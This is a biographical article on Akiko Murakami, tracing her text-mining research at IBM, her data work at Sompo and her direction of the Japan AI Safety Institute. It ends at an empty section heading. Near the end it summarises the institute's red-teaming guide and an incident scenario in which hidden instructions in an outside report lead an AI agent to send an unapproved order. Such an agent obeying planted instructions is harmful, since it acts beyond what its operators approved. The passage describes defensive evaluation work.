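# Akiko Murakami: her career from IBM research and Sompo to the Japan AI Safety Institute

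## Education and text-mining research at IBM Japan, 1999 to 2015

Akiko Murakami is a Japanese language-technology researcher. Since February 2024 she has been executive director of the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI), the government-related body at the centre of the country's work on AI safety. She is also chief data officer of the insurer Sompo Japan and, since 2025, of the wider Sompo group. She joined IBM Japan as a researcher in 1999 and left for Sompo in 2021, according to the Japan AI Safety Institute (2026).

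Murakami researched text mining, the use of software to find patterns in more documents than people could read. It draws on natural language processing (NLP), the field concerned with getting computers to analyse and produce human language. To count complaints about broken modems, for example, a program has to identify the noun and verb in a sentence and how they relate. Murakami did this work before large language models, when researchers supplied much of the knowledge about language themselves through hand-made dictionaries, grammar rules and statistics on which words occur together.

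### From physics to language

Murakami earned a master's degree in physics from Waseda University and then joined IBM's Tokyo Research Laboratory, according to *A text-mining system for knowledge discovery from biomedical documents*, a 2004 paper by Uramoto, Matsuzawa, Murakami and three others.

It is unclear whether she later took a doctorate. On two papers from 2010, she listed the University of Tokyo's Graduate School of Interdisciplinary Information Studies as a second affiliation alongside IBM. Such an affiliation can mean doctoral study but does not always, and no available biography explains it. Neither the J-AISI career summary nor *Akiko Murakami*, the short biography from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI), lists any degrees.

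Other researchers share her name, so searching by name alone is unreliable. The computer-science bibliography dblp has a separate page for her, *Akiko Murakami*, which lists nine papers between 2001 and 2020. The list omits papers she gave at Japanese meetings, so the true number is higher.

UEC's *講師プロフィール* (2015), a speaker profile from the University of Electro-Communications in Tokyo, gives the clearest account of her daily work in the laboratory. She began in text mining by managing parts of speech and building dictionaries, and later moved on to analysing social media. She also co-wrote a book on information technology for "chance discovery" and helped translate a textbook on information retrieval and two editions of *Google Hacks* into Japanese. In a 2024 interview, Gakusei Shinbun's *Akiko Murakami, Executive Officer and General Manager*, she described the period as more than a decade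 of basic research into how computers can understand language.

### TAKMI and the trouble with counting words

Most of this research used or contributed to TAKMI (Text Analysis and Knowledge MIning), a tool for call centres that came from IBM's Tokyo laboratory. IBM later sold the technology as IBM Content Analytics. Call-centre staff type a note on every call, and manufacturers want to know what thousands of those notes have in common. Counting words works poorly because it barely distinguishes sentences that use similar words to say different things. Uramoto and colleagues give the example of "Smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" and a sentence with nearly the same words in which the cancer risk makes the effects of smoking worse. TAKMI parsed each sentence and stored pairs of linked words, such as "modem … broken" or "hard disk … slow", so analysts could see which pairs were becoming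 more common.

The 2004 biomedical version, MedTAKMI, extended this to the 11 million abstracts of the MEDLINE database. Pairs were too coarse for biology, where it matters which protein activates which, so the IBM team extracted triples of subject, verb and object. They also wrote a dictionary of two million biomedical terms, partly so that the program would count "DNA" and "deoxyribonucleic acid" as the same term.

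### Merging different words for one thing

Unlike medical vocabulary, call-centre slang has no reference works from which to build such a dictionary. Staff at the IBM PC Help Center referred to the person on the line as "customer", "cu", "cus", "cust", "end user", "user" or "eu", and might write "tp" in one note and "ThinkPad" in another. In *Term Aggregation* (2004), Murakami and Tetsuya Nasukawa, who was the main author of TAKMI and wrote several papers with her, looked for a way to find these variants automatically. They called the task term aggregation rather than synonym-finding because "customer" and "end user" play the same role in these notes but are not synonyms in general.

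The standard approach was to compare nouns by the verbs they occur with. For each noun, the program counts how often it is the subject or object of each verb, such as how often "customer" is the subject of "boot" or "tp" is the object of "shut off". These counts form a vector, and the similarity of two nouns is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 if they occur with the same verbs in the same proportions and 0 if they share none. The weakness of this approach is that opposites also occur with the same verbs. Customers and call-centre agents both talk, watch and ask, so the program lists "agent" as a variant of "customer".

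Murakami and Nasukawa got around this by observing that a writer mostly uses one term for one thing. If one person uses two nouns in similar ways in their notes, the nouns probably mean different things, because that person would otherwise have used one word for both.

They checked the assumption on five call takers and found it about 80% true, but the call takers varied considerably. Call taker D wrote "eu" 402 times out of 439 (92%), while call taker B wrote "cust" 335 times out of 506 (66%) and used "eu" and "customer" for much of the rest.

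The example they worked through is "battery", and it has three steps.

1. The program ranks the nouns in everybody's notes by similarity to "battery". The top ten are "batt", "batterie", "bat", "cover", "BTY", "batterry", "adapter", "bezel", "cheque" and "screw". Five of the ten are right.
2. It then makes a similar list from each writer's notes alone. For author A the closest match is "battery" itself, followed by "controller", "cover", "APM", "screw" and so on. For author B it is "batt", and further down come "adapter" and "cheque". The top word is probably the writer's own term for a battery, so the program protects it from deletion. It marks the remaining words as noise, meaning things the writer distinguishes from a battery.
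3. It deletes the noise from the first list. "Cover", "adapter", "cheque" and "screw" disappear, leaving the five correct variants and "bezel", the frame around a screen, which slipped through.

Two measures capture the effect. Precision is the share of extracted terms that are correct, and here it rises from 5 in 10 to 5 in 6. Recall is the share of all correct terms that the program manages to extract. The F-measure combines them in one number that is high only if both are high:

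F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For the full test, Murakami and Nasukawa used a month of notes, about five million words, and ten target words whose variants they had listed by hand (7.8 each on average). Using ten writers' notes to delete noise raised the F-measure by 37%, and the gain was still growing as they added writers. Recall fell slightly because a person like call taker B, who uses three words for a customer, will have some real variants marked as noise. Protecting each writer's top word limits this loss. However, when they kept only the top words from ten writers, recall was 0.143, compared with 0.624 for the ordinary method on the whole collection.

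The test was small, with ten target words, and the method needs many notes from each of many identifiable writers. Murakami and Nasukawa thought it would also work for patent applications, where each company has its own terminology, but not for e-mail.

### Who supports and who opposes

By 2004 Murakami was listing "collaborative documents" as a research interest, which in practice meant online discussions. IBM was interested in these because it ran "Jams", short mass discussions among staff and customers, and used the results to help decide where to invest. Governments were starting to hold similar discussions. From 23 February to 15 March 2010, Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry ran an "Idea Box" where the public could post ideas on electronic government and comment on them. It drew 936 ideas, and people's opinions of them then had to be analysed.

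That is harder than it looks, because in a discussion thread "I disagree" usually refers to the previous comment. Suppose the topic is whether business needs face-to-face meetings. One person writes that video calls make travel unnecessary, and the next replies "I disagree". The second person is *in favour* of the original proposition, although nothing in those two words reveals it. Murakami and Raymond (2010), in *Support or Oppose?*, therefore split the problem in two. They first judged each reply only against the comment it answered, and then worked out from the whole network of replies who stood on which side. (Rudy Raymond was a colleague at IBM's Tokyo laboratory.)

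For each pair of participants i and j they computed a "reaction coefficient", a measure of how far the two are at odds:

r(i,j) = αN(disagree) + βN(neutral) + γN(agree)

Each N is the number of replies of that kind between the two people, in either direction, and the weights α, β and γ set how much each kind counts. The preferred setting was α = 1, β = 0.5 and γ = −1, so that disagreement pushes two people apart and agreement pulls them together. Neutral replies push them apart half as much as disagreement does, because earlier work by Rakesh Agrawal and colleagues had found that people mostly reply in order to object.

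The next step, a maximum cut, divides the participants into two camps so that the coefficients between the camps add up to as much as possible. For example, A posts an idea, B replies to A and disagrees, and C replies to B. B's disagreement makes r(A,B) = 1, and r(A,C) = 0 because A and C never exchange a comment. The division then depends on whether C disagrees with B, which makes r(B,C) = 1, or agrees, which makes it −1.

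| Division into camps | Total if C disagrees with B | Total if C agrees with B |
|---|---|---|
| A against B and C | 1 | 1 |
| B against A and C | 2 | 0 |
| C against A and B | 1 | −1 |

If C disagrees with B, the best division puts B alone in one camp and A and C in the other. The camp that includes the person who proposed the idea, here A, is by definition the "support" camp, so C counts as a supporter. If C agrees with B, the best division puts A alone. Agrawal's method, the baseline, treats every reply as disagreement (α = β = γ = 1), so it would have put C with A in both cases.

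One can check every division of three people by hand, but 57 people can be divided in far too many ways for that. Maximum cut is also NP-hard, which means that no known method solves all large cases quickly. Murakami and Raymond used BiqMac, an exact solver that could handle networks of this size. With it, they no longer had to assume, as the earlier work had, that the two camps are about equally large.

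They tested the method on five Idea Box debates. They averaged the percentages of supporters and opponents it classified correctly, so that a program could not score well in a lopsided debate by putting everyone on the bigger side. They left people whose position was unclear out of the score. Two annotators labelled three of the debates, and their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.69 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

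| Debate | People | Baseline | Disagreement only (1, 0, 0) | Neutral added (1, 0.5, 0) | Agreement added (1, 0.5, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Compulsory IT education | 45 | 47.86 | 66.67 | 54.52 | 54.05 |
| 2. Spare parts for computers | 21 | 66.43 | 76.43 | 76.43 | 89.29 |
| 3. Basic income | 57 | 46.47 | 48.88 | 42.63 | 55.45 |
| 4. Voting over closed networks | 40 | 53.19 | 51.52 | 55.36 | 77.60 |
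| 5. Digital books in libraries | 12 | 66.67 | 58.33 | 66.67 | 75.00 |

The full setting beats the baseline in all five debates, by about 14 points on average. (In their discussion the authors except the first debate, but their own numbers show a gain of six points there too. What is true is that counting disagreement alone did better still in that debate.)

The reply classifier was surprisingly inaccurate. It looked for stock phrases such as "I agree with you" and for favourable or unfavourable wording, subtracted the negative matches from the positive ones, and called the reply neutral if the result was zero. On the three debates where Murakami and Raymond checked it, it missed about three quarters of the agreeing and disagreeing replies (average recall 0.26), and nearly half of the agreement and disagreement labels it did assign were wrong (average precision 0.56). One likely reason the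 whole method still worked is that a missed reply counts as neutral, which is a half-strength version of Agrawal's assumption and so does limited harm. Having several remarks from each participant also helps. Debate 2 had the worst recall of the three (0.14) but the best final accuracy, and its participants wrote an average of 6.2 remarks each. In debate 1 they averaged 1.7, which Murakami and Raymond gave as the reason for its weaker result.

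Even perfect reply labels did not always improve the method's accuracy. In a Japanese companion paper, *Mining Opinions from Textual Contents and Reply Activities in Online Debates*, Murakami and Raymond (2010) labelled the replies in four debates by hand. Accuracy rose from 46.47 to 67.31 in one debate and from 53.19 to 80.43 in another, but it fell from 66.67 to 61.67 in a third, where nearly all replies were neutral, and from 57.14 to 35.71 in the last.

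That final drop is partly due to the scoring method. Only eight people in the debate had a clear position, seven for and one against, so the lone opponent counted for half the score. The percentages imply that the baseline placed two of the eight correctly and the new method five, but the new method got the opponent wrong. A few debates this small provide little evidence of how well the method would work elsewhere, though the idea of judging replies individually and positions across the whole debate seems sound.

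Both papers include thanks to Kenji Hiramoto, a ministry adviser who helped run the Idea Box. Someone of the same name is now one of Murakami's deputies at the Japan AI Safety Institute.

### Tweets after the March 2011 earthquake

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake and a tsunami struck north-eastern Japan. Phone networks failed, but much of the country still had internet access, and people turned to Twitter. Murakami and Nasukawa used TAKMI to analyse the tweets. Their two-page paper, published in 2012, reads more like a report from an emergency than a finished experiment. It is one of nine papers that dblp lists under Murakami's name.

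They wanted to find out what people were short of, and whether a text-mining tool could identify those shortages without weeks of preparation. They collected Japanese tweets containing words such as "earthquake" and "disaster-affected", and from 14 March also "nuclear plants". One set of 280,429 tweets covered 13 to 16 March, and a longer set of 1,135,495 ran to 28 March.

At first they used no special dictionary. They had the system find the nouns most closely tied to the 1,251 tweets in the smaller set that contained the Japanese for "not enough". Personnel ranked first by a wide margin, followed by supplies, heating oil, medicine, electric power and food. Such a list is useful within days of a disaster, but it also contained "consideration", presumably because people were complaining about a lack of it, and other nouns that just happened to be in the same tweet.

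Murakami and Nasukawa wrote a small dictionary of sentence patterns, such as "cannot buy [noun]" and "[noun] is sold out", and ran it on the data up to 28 March. The system now picked out a noun only when it was grammatically the thing that had run out. It found 1,015 such nouns, with water, batteries, rice, gasoline and toilet paper at the top of the list. The top twenty also included two less predictable items, yogurt and natto (fermented soybeans), which they explained take electricity to produce and store. Mentions of cigarettes and ice cream grew later, which they took as a sign that conditions were improving, while demand for water rose with the fear of radioactive contamination.

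They also searched for fraud and found words for fraud and cheating in 33,651 tweets. "Donation" was closely associated with these words, and looking into it led them to "jewels" and then to a scheme in which criminals visited old people at home and asked them to donate unused jewellery to the relief effort. From place names in the tweets, they concluded that the fraud had started in Fukuoka, Hokkaido and Nagano at about the same time and then spread across Kyushu, in the south-west.

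This last claim is the weakest in the paper. It depends on 37 tweets, and the authors had not analysed retweets or replies, so they could not distinguish a spreading crime from a spreading warning about one. People in the worst-hit areas had no power and could not tweet, as the authors acknowledged, so some of the empty shelves in the shortage lists may well have been in places the tsunami never reached. The authors also did not measure precision or recall, or compare the lists with what relief workers found on the ground. They showed that the tool could produce plausible leads quickly, but nobody checked how many of the leads were right.

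Murakami volunteered after the earthquake, and in 2015 she co-founded a group that gives relief workers IT support. She also continued to research disasters. *Early Detection of Disasters with Contextual Information on Twitter* (Saito, Ikawa and colleagues, 2014), which Murakami co-wrote, describes a method meant to detect disasters as they began. The method linked words that appeared together in tweets and checked how differently people phrased their messages about the same topic, on the assumption that a real disaster makes many people write in their own words. On real Twitter data, it detected disasters before the media reported them. In 2020, after she had moved from the research laboratory to software development, Murakami published a follow-up to the earthquake study with Nasukawa and two others in IBM's research journal. It was about mapping needs and problems in a disaster area by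 place and time.

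## From software development to data leadership at Sompo, 2015 to 2026

### IT DART

Murakami studied tweets about the March 2011 earthquake, but she also wanted to help directly. She told Gakusei Shinbun that she was not good at manual labour, so she looked for a way to help through computing and started a volunteer group. The group, the IT Disaster Assistance and Response Team (IT DART), began in 2015, although the interview gives the impression that she started it right after the earthquake. It helps disaster victims indirectly, through relief organisations.

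Relief organisations need this because a disaster destroys information along with buildings. In 2011 the tsunami brought down town halls along the coast and cut communications. In *Disaster Relief and Information Technology for "Mutual Aid"* (2021), Shoko Miyagawa, a medical academic at Keio University and then IT DART's representative director, recalled hearing "There is no information" from residents and relief workers alike. A 2016 article in the Keio SFC Journal, *大規模災害時の支援活動における情報技術の役割* ("The role of information technology in relief work after large disasters"), mentions dialysis patients, who may have to leave the area to continue treatment. To decide whether to leave, they need to know which hospitals are damaged, when those will reopen and what transport is running.

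Relief groups had a similar problem. Each group learned what people needed by going to the area and asking, and the number of groups doing this kept growing. The same article reports that one national network grew from 193 member groups in March 2011 to 640 in July 2015.

IT DART collects, sorts and publishes information about disasters, and supports private relief groups in particular, according to *災害支援を情報で支援する* ("Supporting disaster relief with information") (Sato, 2024). Its work is similar to what Murakami had tried with the earthquake tweets, except that the relief groups are there to use the results. Dai Sato, another representative director of IT DART, managed networks at a university hospital and worked in the hospital's emergency headquarters in 2011.

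Stanford HAI says Murakami founded IT DART and became a board member. But in *都民に信頼されるAI* ("AI that Tokyo residents can trust"), slides for a Tokyo government seminar in August 2025, she described herself as a founding member and its auditor (*kanji*). The auditor of a Japanese association checks the directors' conduct and accounts and cannot also be a director, so either she had left the board by then or Stanford HAI uses "board member" loosely. She also taught part-time at Kyoto University's Disaster Prevention Research Institute until March 2024.

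### Five years on Watson

In January 2016, Murakami moved from IBM's research laboratory in Tokyo to its software development laboratory in the same city. According to Stanford HAI, she spent the next five years working on Watson as an architect. A software architect decides which components a system should have and how they fit together.

Watson was originally a question-answering computer that beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. IBM then used the name as a brand for AI products that it sold to businesses for tasks such as searching documents and running chatbots. The Watson range came to include IBM Content Analytics, the product that grew out of TAKMI. Her change of laboratory may therefore not have taken her far from text mining, but this is the least documented period of her career, and her biographies do not name the Watson products she worked on.

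### Why she went to an insurer

Murakami told Gakusei Shinbun that she gradually decided she wanted to spend the rest of her career doing something useful for society with software. During the COVID-19 pandemic, a senior former colleague who then worked at Sompo Japan asked her to help with its digital transformation, which meant using software to change how the company works and what it sells.

She would not have joined just any company that uses software rather than making it. Her volunteering led her to choose Sompo Japan, a non-life insurer that pays for damage from accidents and natural disasters, because she felt that working there would let her help people hit by a disaster. She gave this account three years after the move, to students who wanted career advice, and such stories tend to get neater with time. Still, the earthquake study and IT DART show that she was interested in disasters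 well before the job offer.

### Her posts since 2021

Murakami listed her posts by month in the 2025 slides.

| From | Company | Post |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Sompo Japan | General manager for special assignments, digital transformation department |
| October 2021 | Sompo Japan | Head of the digital transformation department |
| April 2022 | Sompo Japan | Executive officer and chief digital officer, still head of the department |
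| April 2024 | Sompo Japan | Executive officer and chief data officer, head of the department for data-driven management |
| April 2025 | SOMPO Holdings (the parent company) | Managing executive officer and group chief data officer |

She kept the 2024 post when she took the 2025 one.

There is no sign that her Sompo posts changed in 2026. Women AI Initiative Japan's *Four New Expert Advisors Appointed to WAIJ to Accelerate Female AI Talent* (2026), an April press release about an advisory role she had accepted, listed both. An article she published in May still listed the group post.

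Sompo Holdings' securities report (June 2026) does not list Murakami among the officers because it covers only directors and *shikkōyaku*, the officers whom a board appoints under company law. She is a *shikkōyakuin*, a rank that companies create themselves. English translations often use "executive officer" for both.

### Two jobs called CDO

Murakami has been both chief digital officer and chief data officer at the same company. Both titles shorten to CDO, so her slides use CDO for the digital post and CDaO for the data post.

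The chief digital officer's job is to change the business. Murakami gave two examples in Gakusei Shinbun. Customers can renew insurance online, where they used to fill in paper forms face to face, and she hoped travellers would be able to buy cancellation cover on the same web page as the trip. She thought people know such cover is a good idea but find it a nuisance to arrange after booking, and then forget. The chief data officer is responsible for whether the company's records are accurate, who may use them and for what, and whether staff can find them. She called her data department the "unsung heroes" behind the people who deal with customers.

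Short profiles of her often mix up the two jobs. Stanford HAI and the Singapore Conference on AI (2025) both give her title as chief data officer but describe her work as the digital transformation of insurance, which was her previous job. Probably someone updated the title in an old biography and left the rest unchanged. The jobs are easy to confuse because she set up a data team soon after arriving in 2021, well before she had "data" in her title.

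Other people have been chief digital officer at the parent company, Sompo Holdings, which lists Koichi Narasaki in the post from 2017 to 2022 and again from April 2024. In September 2025 the group gave the job jointly to Masayuki Kimura and Ryuichi Yoshimura, according to Coverager's *Sompo names co-chief digital officers*. Yoshimura had been a chief data officer at JPMorgan Securities and so, like Murakami, has held both titles.

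### Making 20 million customers' data usable

Most of the detail about Murakami's work at Sompo comes from *Data-driven management*, her May 2026 article for the IT-services company Kyndryl (2026). The figures below are her own, not audited company results.

One of her first steps in 2021 was "Akiko's Room", a weekly hour when anyone at the company could discuss a digital problem. People told her what they wanted digitalisation to achieve but rarely mentioned data. She concluded that many departments did not see their own records as valuable, and soon afterwards set up a data analysis centre. She staffed it partly with people who had long worked with data in areas such as product design and so already knew the insurance business.

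Sompo Japan has contracts with more than 20 million customers. Departments used to keep their figures in separate spreadsheets, so even neighbouring teams could not tell which of them was doing better. The "SJ-R Dashboard" replaced these spreadsheets with a single database. All employees, including the chief executive, use it and can compare departments with each other and with the whole company.

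Murakami acknowledges that a dashboard only shows an employee what is happening. The employee still has to ask why, what to do about it and which missing data would help next time. She also thinks a company becomes data-driven only when people start to decide differently because they trust the data. That test is sensible but hard for an outsider to apply, and her article gives no example of a decision that the dashboard changed.

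### AI in sales, claims and underwriting

In the 2025 slides, Murakami named sales, claims payment and underwriting (deciding whether to insure someone and at what price) as the areas where AI should assist staff and do what people cannot. Public detail on the three areas varies a lot.

The best salespeople had taught themselves to use data from outside vendors, but nobody else benefited from it. Murakami's team combines that data with the company's own and tries to work out what the best salespeople do, so that others can copy it. The work was still in progress in 2026, and she reported no effect on sales.

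The most concrete example is in claims, a service called Building Smart Estimate. After an accident or a natural disaster, someone photographs the damaged part of the building with a smartphone app, and the AI analyses the picture and estimates the repair cost. Murakami wrote for Kyndryl that calculating a payment used to take two weeks on average and "can now be completed in about one hour". This project comes closest to her reason for joining Sompo.

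The two figures are not quite comparable, because two weeks was an average over past claims, while one hour is what the service can do. She did not say what share of claims go through the service or how often its estimates are wrong, and accuracy matters to customers at least as much as speed. The article's figure of a cut of around 30% in the burden on frontline staff was a target the company set at the start. She said "We did not achieve everything" but did not specify which targets the company had missed.

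Murakami mentioned underwriting as an area that data could reshape, but she named no specific project and gave no further detail in her slides.

### Rules for the data that AI can use

In January 2026 SOMPO Holdings gave an AI agent tool to about 30,000 employees of its Japanese companies. Murakami's main concern was whether the data behind the tool was accurate and good enough to support decisions, and whether the company was permitted to use that data. She was less concerned about whether people would use the interface.

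Her example is a claim that depends on the wording of the customer's policy. An insurer changes its terms over the years, so two customers with the same kind of cover may have different rights. An AI tool that cannot match a contract number to the terms that apply may answer from terms ten years out of date, and the answer would probably look fine to an employee who did not check.

Murakami enforces a rule that AI may access only data that people have reviewed and cleared. Employees who turn sensitive contract or claims records into statistical datasets must also label each dataset with who made it, how, from which sources, for whom and for what purpose. The company keeps the labels in one searchable catalogue.

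If somebody later finds an error in a source, the labels let the company trace which datasets contain it. They would not by themselves solve the problem of outdated policy terms, because the company also needs a reliable link from every contract to the right version of its wording. The company has more than 20 million customers, so people can hardly read every record before an AI tool does, and the review presumably applies to whole datasets or kinds of document. She does not explain how the review works in practice or how much it slows things down. She does acknowledge a tension between control and access. In her view, data is worth nothing if it is so tightly controlled that nobody can use it, or if everybody can reach it but nobody looks after it.

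### When staff did not want efficiency

When Murakami first told frontline staff that digital tools would make their jobs easier, some of them resisted. Somebody then told her that this was the wrong approach. She told Gakusei Shinbun that many people at Sompo work there because they want to help others, and that they worried efficiency would make them less close to their customers. Her team had not realised this. She began to tell staff that more efficient work would give them more time with customers, and she believes this motivated them.

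She connects this with a phrase from a book title by the roboticist Takeo Kanade, "Think like an amateur, act like an expert". The amateur questions the habits in a process, while the expert knows the constraints and customs of the people who carry it out. Without the expert's knowledge, she said, a digital department forces tools on staff who do not accept them. By 2026 she had extended the lesson to data and AI. She wrote for Kyndryl that a technically correct explanation may never lead to anything if nobody understands it, so it is sometimes better to begin by helping people picture how their work will change.

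In the same article, Murakami wrote that the 30% target for Building Smart Estimate would let the company move staff to other work "or manage operations with fewer people". The second option conflicts with the promise of more time for customers, because an hour used to reduce the workforce can't also be spent on a customer. She argues that Japan is short of workers, so an insurer has to prepare for a time when it cannot hire enough of them. That is reasonable, and if the shortage is severe enough, automation may be the only way to keep any time for customers. But it is a different argument from the one that won over her colleagues, and Sompo could measure whether they got the extra time.

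## First director of the Japan AI Safety Institute, 2024 to 2026

### Why Japan founded the institute

Murakami was still Sompo Japan's chief digital officer when the government put her in charge of J-AISI in February 2024. The institute came out of international talks on generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images and other content. Prime Minister Fumio Kishida had proposed these talks, the Hiroshima AI Process, at the G7 summit in May 2023. By October the G7 countries had agreed on guiding principles and a code of conduct for advanced AI, according to AISI Japan's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）について* (2024), a set of slides with the institute's own timeline. (AISI Japan is another of its names.)

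Some governments also wanted their own body to test the technology. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, announced the UK's AI Safety Institute on 2 November 2023. Kishida said in December that Japan would have one too, and in early February 2024 the United States announced who would lead its institute. In *AISIの活動紹介* (2026) ("Introduction to the institute's activities"), her slides for an event that May, Murakami counted Japan's institute as the third in the world.

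J-AISI opened on 14 February 2024. In *Launch of AI Safety Institute* (2024), a release from the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), the government named Murakami as director and gave the institute three provisional tasks: to study standards for AI safety, to work out how to evaluate it, and to cooperate with similar bodies abroad. Murakami wrote in *世界のAI安全性の動きとAIセーフティーインスティテュートについて* (2025) that her post began in April 2024, but had given February in her slides of the previous October.

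METI gave no reason in the release for choosing her. Nor did the Cabinet Office's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の今後の活動について* (2024) ("Future activities of the AI Safety Institute"), a paper from the same month, which only summed up her career at IBM and Sompo and mentioned her teaching at Kyoto University. The government may have wanted somebody who knew both language software and the companies that use it, but this is a guess.

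### What the director decides

Murakami runs the institute's projects, while the government sets the policy behind them. According to AISI Japan's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026), the institute follows directives from the Cabinet Office and other ministries when it studies standards and evaluation methods. The UK instead combines policy and technical decisions in one institute inside a ministry.

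The Cabinet Office leads a council of ministries and related organisations, which considers government policy on AI safety. Murakami chairs the institute's steering committee, which discusses the institute's projects and reports plans and results to the council. In its founding paper, the Cabinet Office expected the council to meet two or three times a year and the steering committee every month.

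The monthly committee gives Murakami a regular say in what the institute works on, such as which guide to write next, but she shares that say with section heads from the ministries and with partner institutions. She also can't freely choose the institute's position abroad, because the founding paper requires J-AISI to check with the ministries before it deals with its foreign counterparts and to report the results to them promptly.

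Nine ministries and agencies took part at the launch: the Cabinet Office, the Cabinet Secretariat, the National Police Agency, the Digital Agency, and the ministries for internal affairs, foreign affairs, education, the economy and defence. The health, agriculture and land ministries had joined by April 2025, bringing the total to twelve.

Five related organisations also take part. Four are research institutes: AIST for industrial science, NICT for communications technology, NII for informatics, and RIKEN for the natural sciences. The fifth is the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a government-funded body that houses J-AISI's secretariat. AISI Japan's *Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI)* (2026), the institute's English slides from July, calls it the "Innovation Platform Agency". A partnership agreement from August 2024 covers joint research between these organisations and the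 institute.

J-AISI has no regulatory powers, so it cannot license an AI model, block its release or fine its developer. Japan's AI Act of June 2025 obliges companies to cooperate with official measures, but even the government may only investigate and give guidance and advice, according to 日本時事新聞's November 2026 news report *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討*.

That may change. According to the report, a Cabinet Office working group wants to add safety duties and orders backed by penalties. A week later 日本時事新聞 reported the group's outline. The duties would apply to Japanese and foreign providers of powerful AI that criminals could misuse for cyberattacks or for terrorism, for example with chemical or biological weapons. Companies would face penalties only for failing to report or to obey an order.

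Somebody would then have to judge whether a company's safety measures are good enough. Murakami's May slides already listed technical support for both voluntary rules and binding law among J-AISI's tasks, so the institute is an obvious candidate for the technical side of that work, although enforcing a rule is a different job from helping to write it.

### Holding the post alongside Sompo

Murakami has stayed at Sompo while directing the institute. In *日本のAI戦略を支えるAI安全性についてとAI Safety Instituteのご紹介* (2024), her slides for a trade fair in October 2024, she wrote that she was doing both jobs. Her post at the institute is part-time, according to 日本時事新聞's *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合* (2026), a report on a workshop between the Japanese and South Korean institutes. That article, dated 23 October 2026, is the most recent evidence that she is still director.

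Her responsibilities at Sompo have grown since she took the post, and it is unclear how she divides her time. By July 2026 she had three senior deputies at the institute: Satoshi Sekine, Kenji Hiramoto and Suguru Nishimura, who is also secretary general. Nishimura opened the workshop with South Korea and Hiramoto closed it. Presumably the deputies and the secretariat do much of the daily management.

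The arrangement raises a question about conflicts of interest. J-AISI advises companies on how to test AI and look after their data, and Sompo uses AI on a large scale. In theory, a director in Murakami's position could steer the institute towards advice that suits her employer.

For now the scope for this looks small. The institute's guidance is voluntary, so making it lenient would not spare Sompo any legal duty, and ministry officials sit on the committee that discusses the institute's projects. The conflict would matter more if J-AISI's evaluations began to have legal consequences. Even then it might be indirect, because the duties in the November outline apply to providers of powerful AI, and Sompo is mainly a user.

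The arrangement also has some merit, because at Sompo Murakami has to deal with the problems that the institute writes about, such as an AI tool that answers from outdated records. Someone who has only worked in government might underestimate how hard it is to get 30,000 employees to follow a guide.

### Guides for companies

J-AISI publishes most of its work under its own name, so Murakami's personal contribution is hard to judge. These are the main results of her time as director so far.

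| Date | Output |
|---|---|
| February to August 2024 | Comparison of Japanese and American guidance on AI risk |
| September 2024 | Red-teaming guide, first edition |
| February 2025 | First annual status report |
| March 2025 | New editions of the evaluation and red-teaming guides; overview of known attacks on AI systems |
| July 2025 | Reports on the second and third joint international tests |
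| September 2025 | Free evaluation software |
| October 2025 | Memorandum of cooperation with Anthropic |
| December 2025 | Guidebook on data quality, version 1.01 |
| January 2026 | Book on responding to AI incidents; Hiroshima Global Forum for Trustworthy AI, held jointly with the Cabinet Office |
| March 2026 | Status report for the fiscal year 2025 |
| May 2026 | Memorandum of cooperation with OpenAI |
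| October 2026 | First technical workshop with the South Korean institute |

The institute began by comparing Japan's AI Guidelines for Business with the framework for managing AI risk from NIST, the US standards agency. J-AISI first compared how the two documents define seven elements of trustworthy AI. It then went through them topic by topic, because two documents can define a word the same way and still use it differently. It found slight differences in emphasis but no major ones in how they use the main terms. This matters to companies that operate in both countries and do not want to run two separate safety programmes.

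The evaluation guide builds on that comparison to help companies that develop or provide AI systems decide what to check. J-AISI named six elements of AI safety (human-centredness, safety, fairness, privacy, security and transparency) and organised the checks under ten headings. The March 2025 edition added examples for multimodal systems, which handle images or sound as well as text.

The red-teaming guide is about a particular kind of test, in which people attack a system to find out whether its protections hold. The first edition, from 25 September 2024, explained who should do this, when, and how to plan it. Six months later the institute added a full worked example, with the documents that a team produces along the way:

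1. The team writes risk scenarios, which describe the harm that could happen.
2. It turns them into attack scenarios, which describe how an attacker could cause that harm.
3. It carries out the attacks and reports the results.
4. It writes a final report.

The example is a system that looks up outside documents and uses them in its answers. An insurance assistant that searches policy terms would be one. The example covers only text, so a company would have to plan separately for attacks through images or sound, as 日本時事新聞 pointed out. The South Korean institute presented its work on such attacks at the October workshop.

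Companies that use guides like these still have to write their own test questions, which takes expertise and a lot of trial and error, so J-AISI released free software with test data in September 2025. J-AISI reused existing open-source programs for the automatic tests and concentrated on what they lacked. For example, a prototype included questions that a person has to answer, such as whether the company properly tracks where its data came from.

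About ten companies then joined a task force to discuss how the software matched their own problems, and around 100 people attended its public meeting in February 2026. These figures are some sign of interest, but they do not show how many companies use the software or have found a fault with it.

The incident book is based on the assumption that some failures will happen anyway. Murakami used one of its scenarios in *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート 2026年度以降の活動の方向性について* (2026) ("The institute's direction from fiscal 2026"), her slides for a March meeting. In the scenario, a company uses an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, to read outside reports, plan production and ship goods. One of the reports contains hidden instructions, and the agent sends out an order that nobody approved. Checking only whether the agent reaches its goal would miss this danger, so the institute also wants to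 evaluate the steps the agent takes.

### Tests with other countries and agreements with AI companies

J-AISI belongs to an international network of AI safety institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. The network has ten members and was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in February 2026.

In the network's joint multilingual tests, several institutes evaluate the same model and compare their results. The tests are useful for Japan because a model that behaves safely in English may not do so in Japanese. Differences between the institutes' results can also reveal problems in the tests. The Japanese institute published the reports on the second and third joint tests in July 2025.

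The two memoranda are with the American AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI. Under the first, from 29 October 2025, Anthropic and J-AISI exchange information and good practice on how companies can evaluate a model's abilities, failures and risks, according to AISI Japan's *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました。* (2025). This lets the institute learn from a company whose models it has no legal power to inspect.

### The 2026 reorganisation

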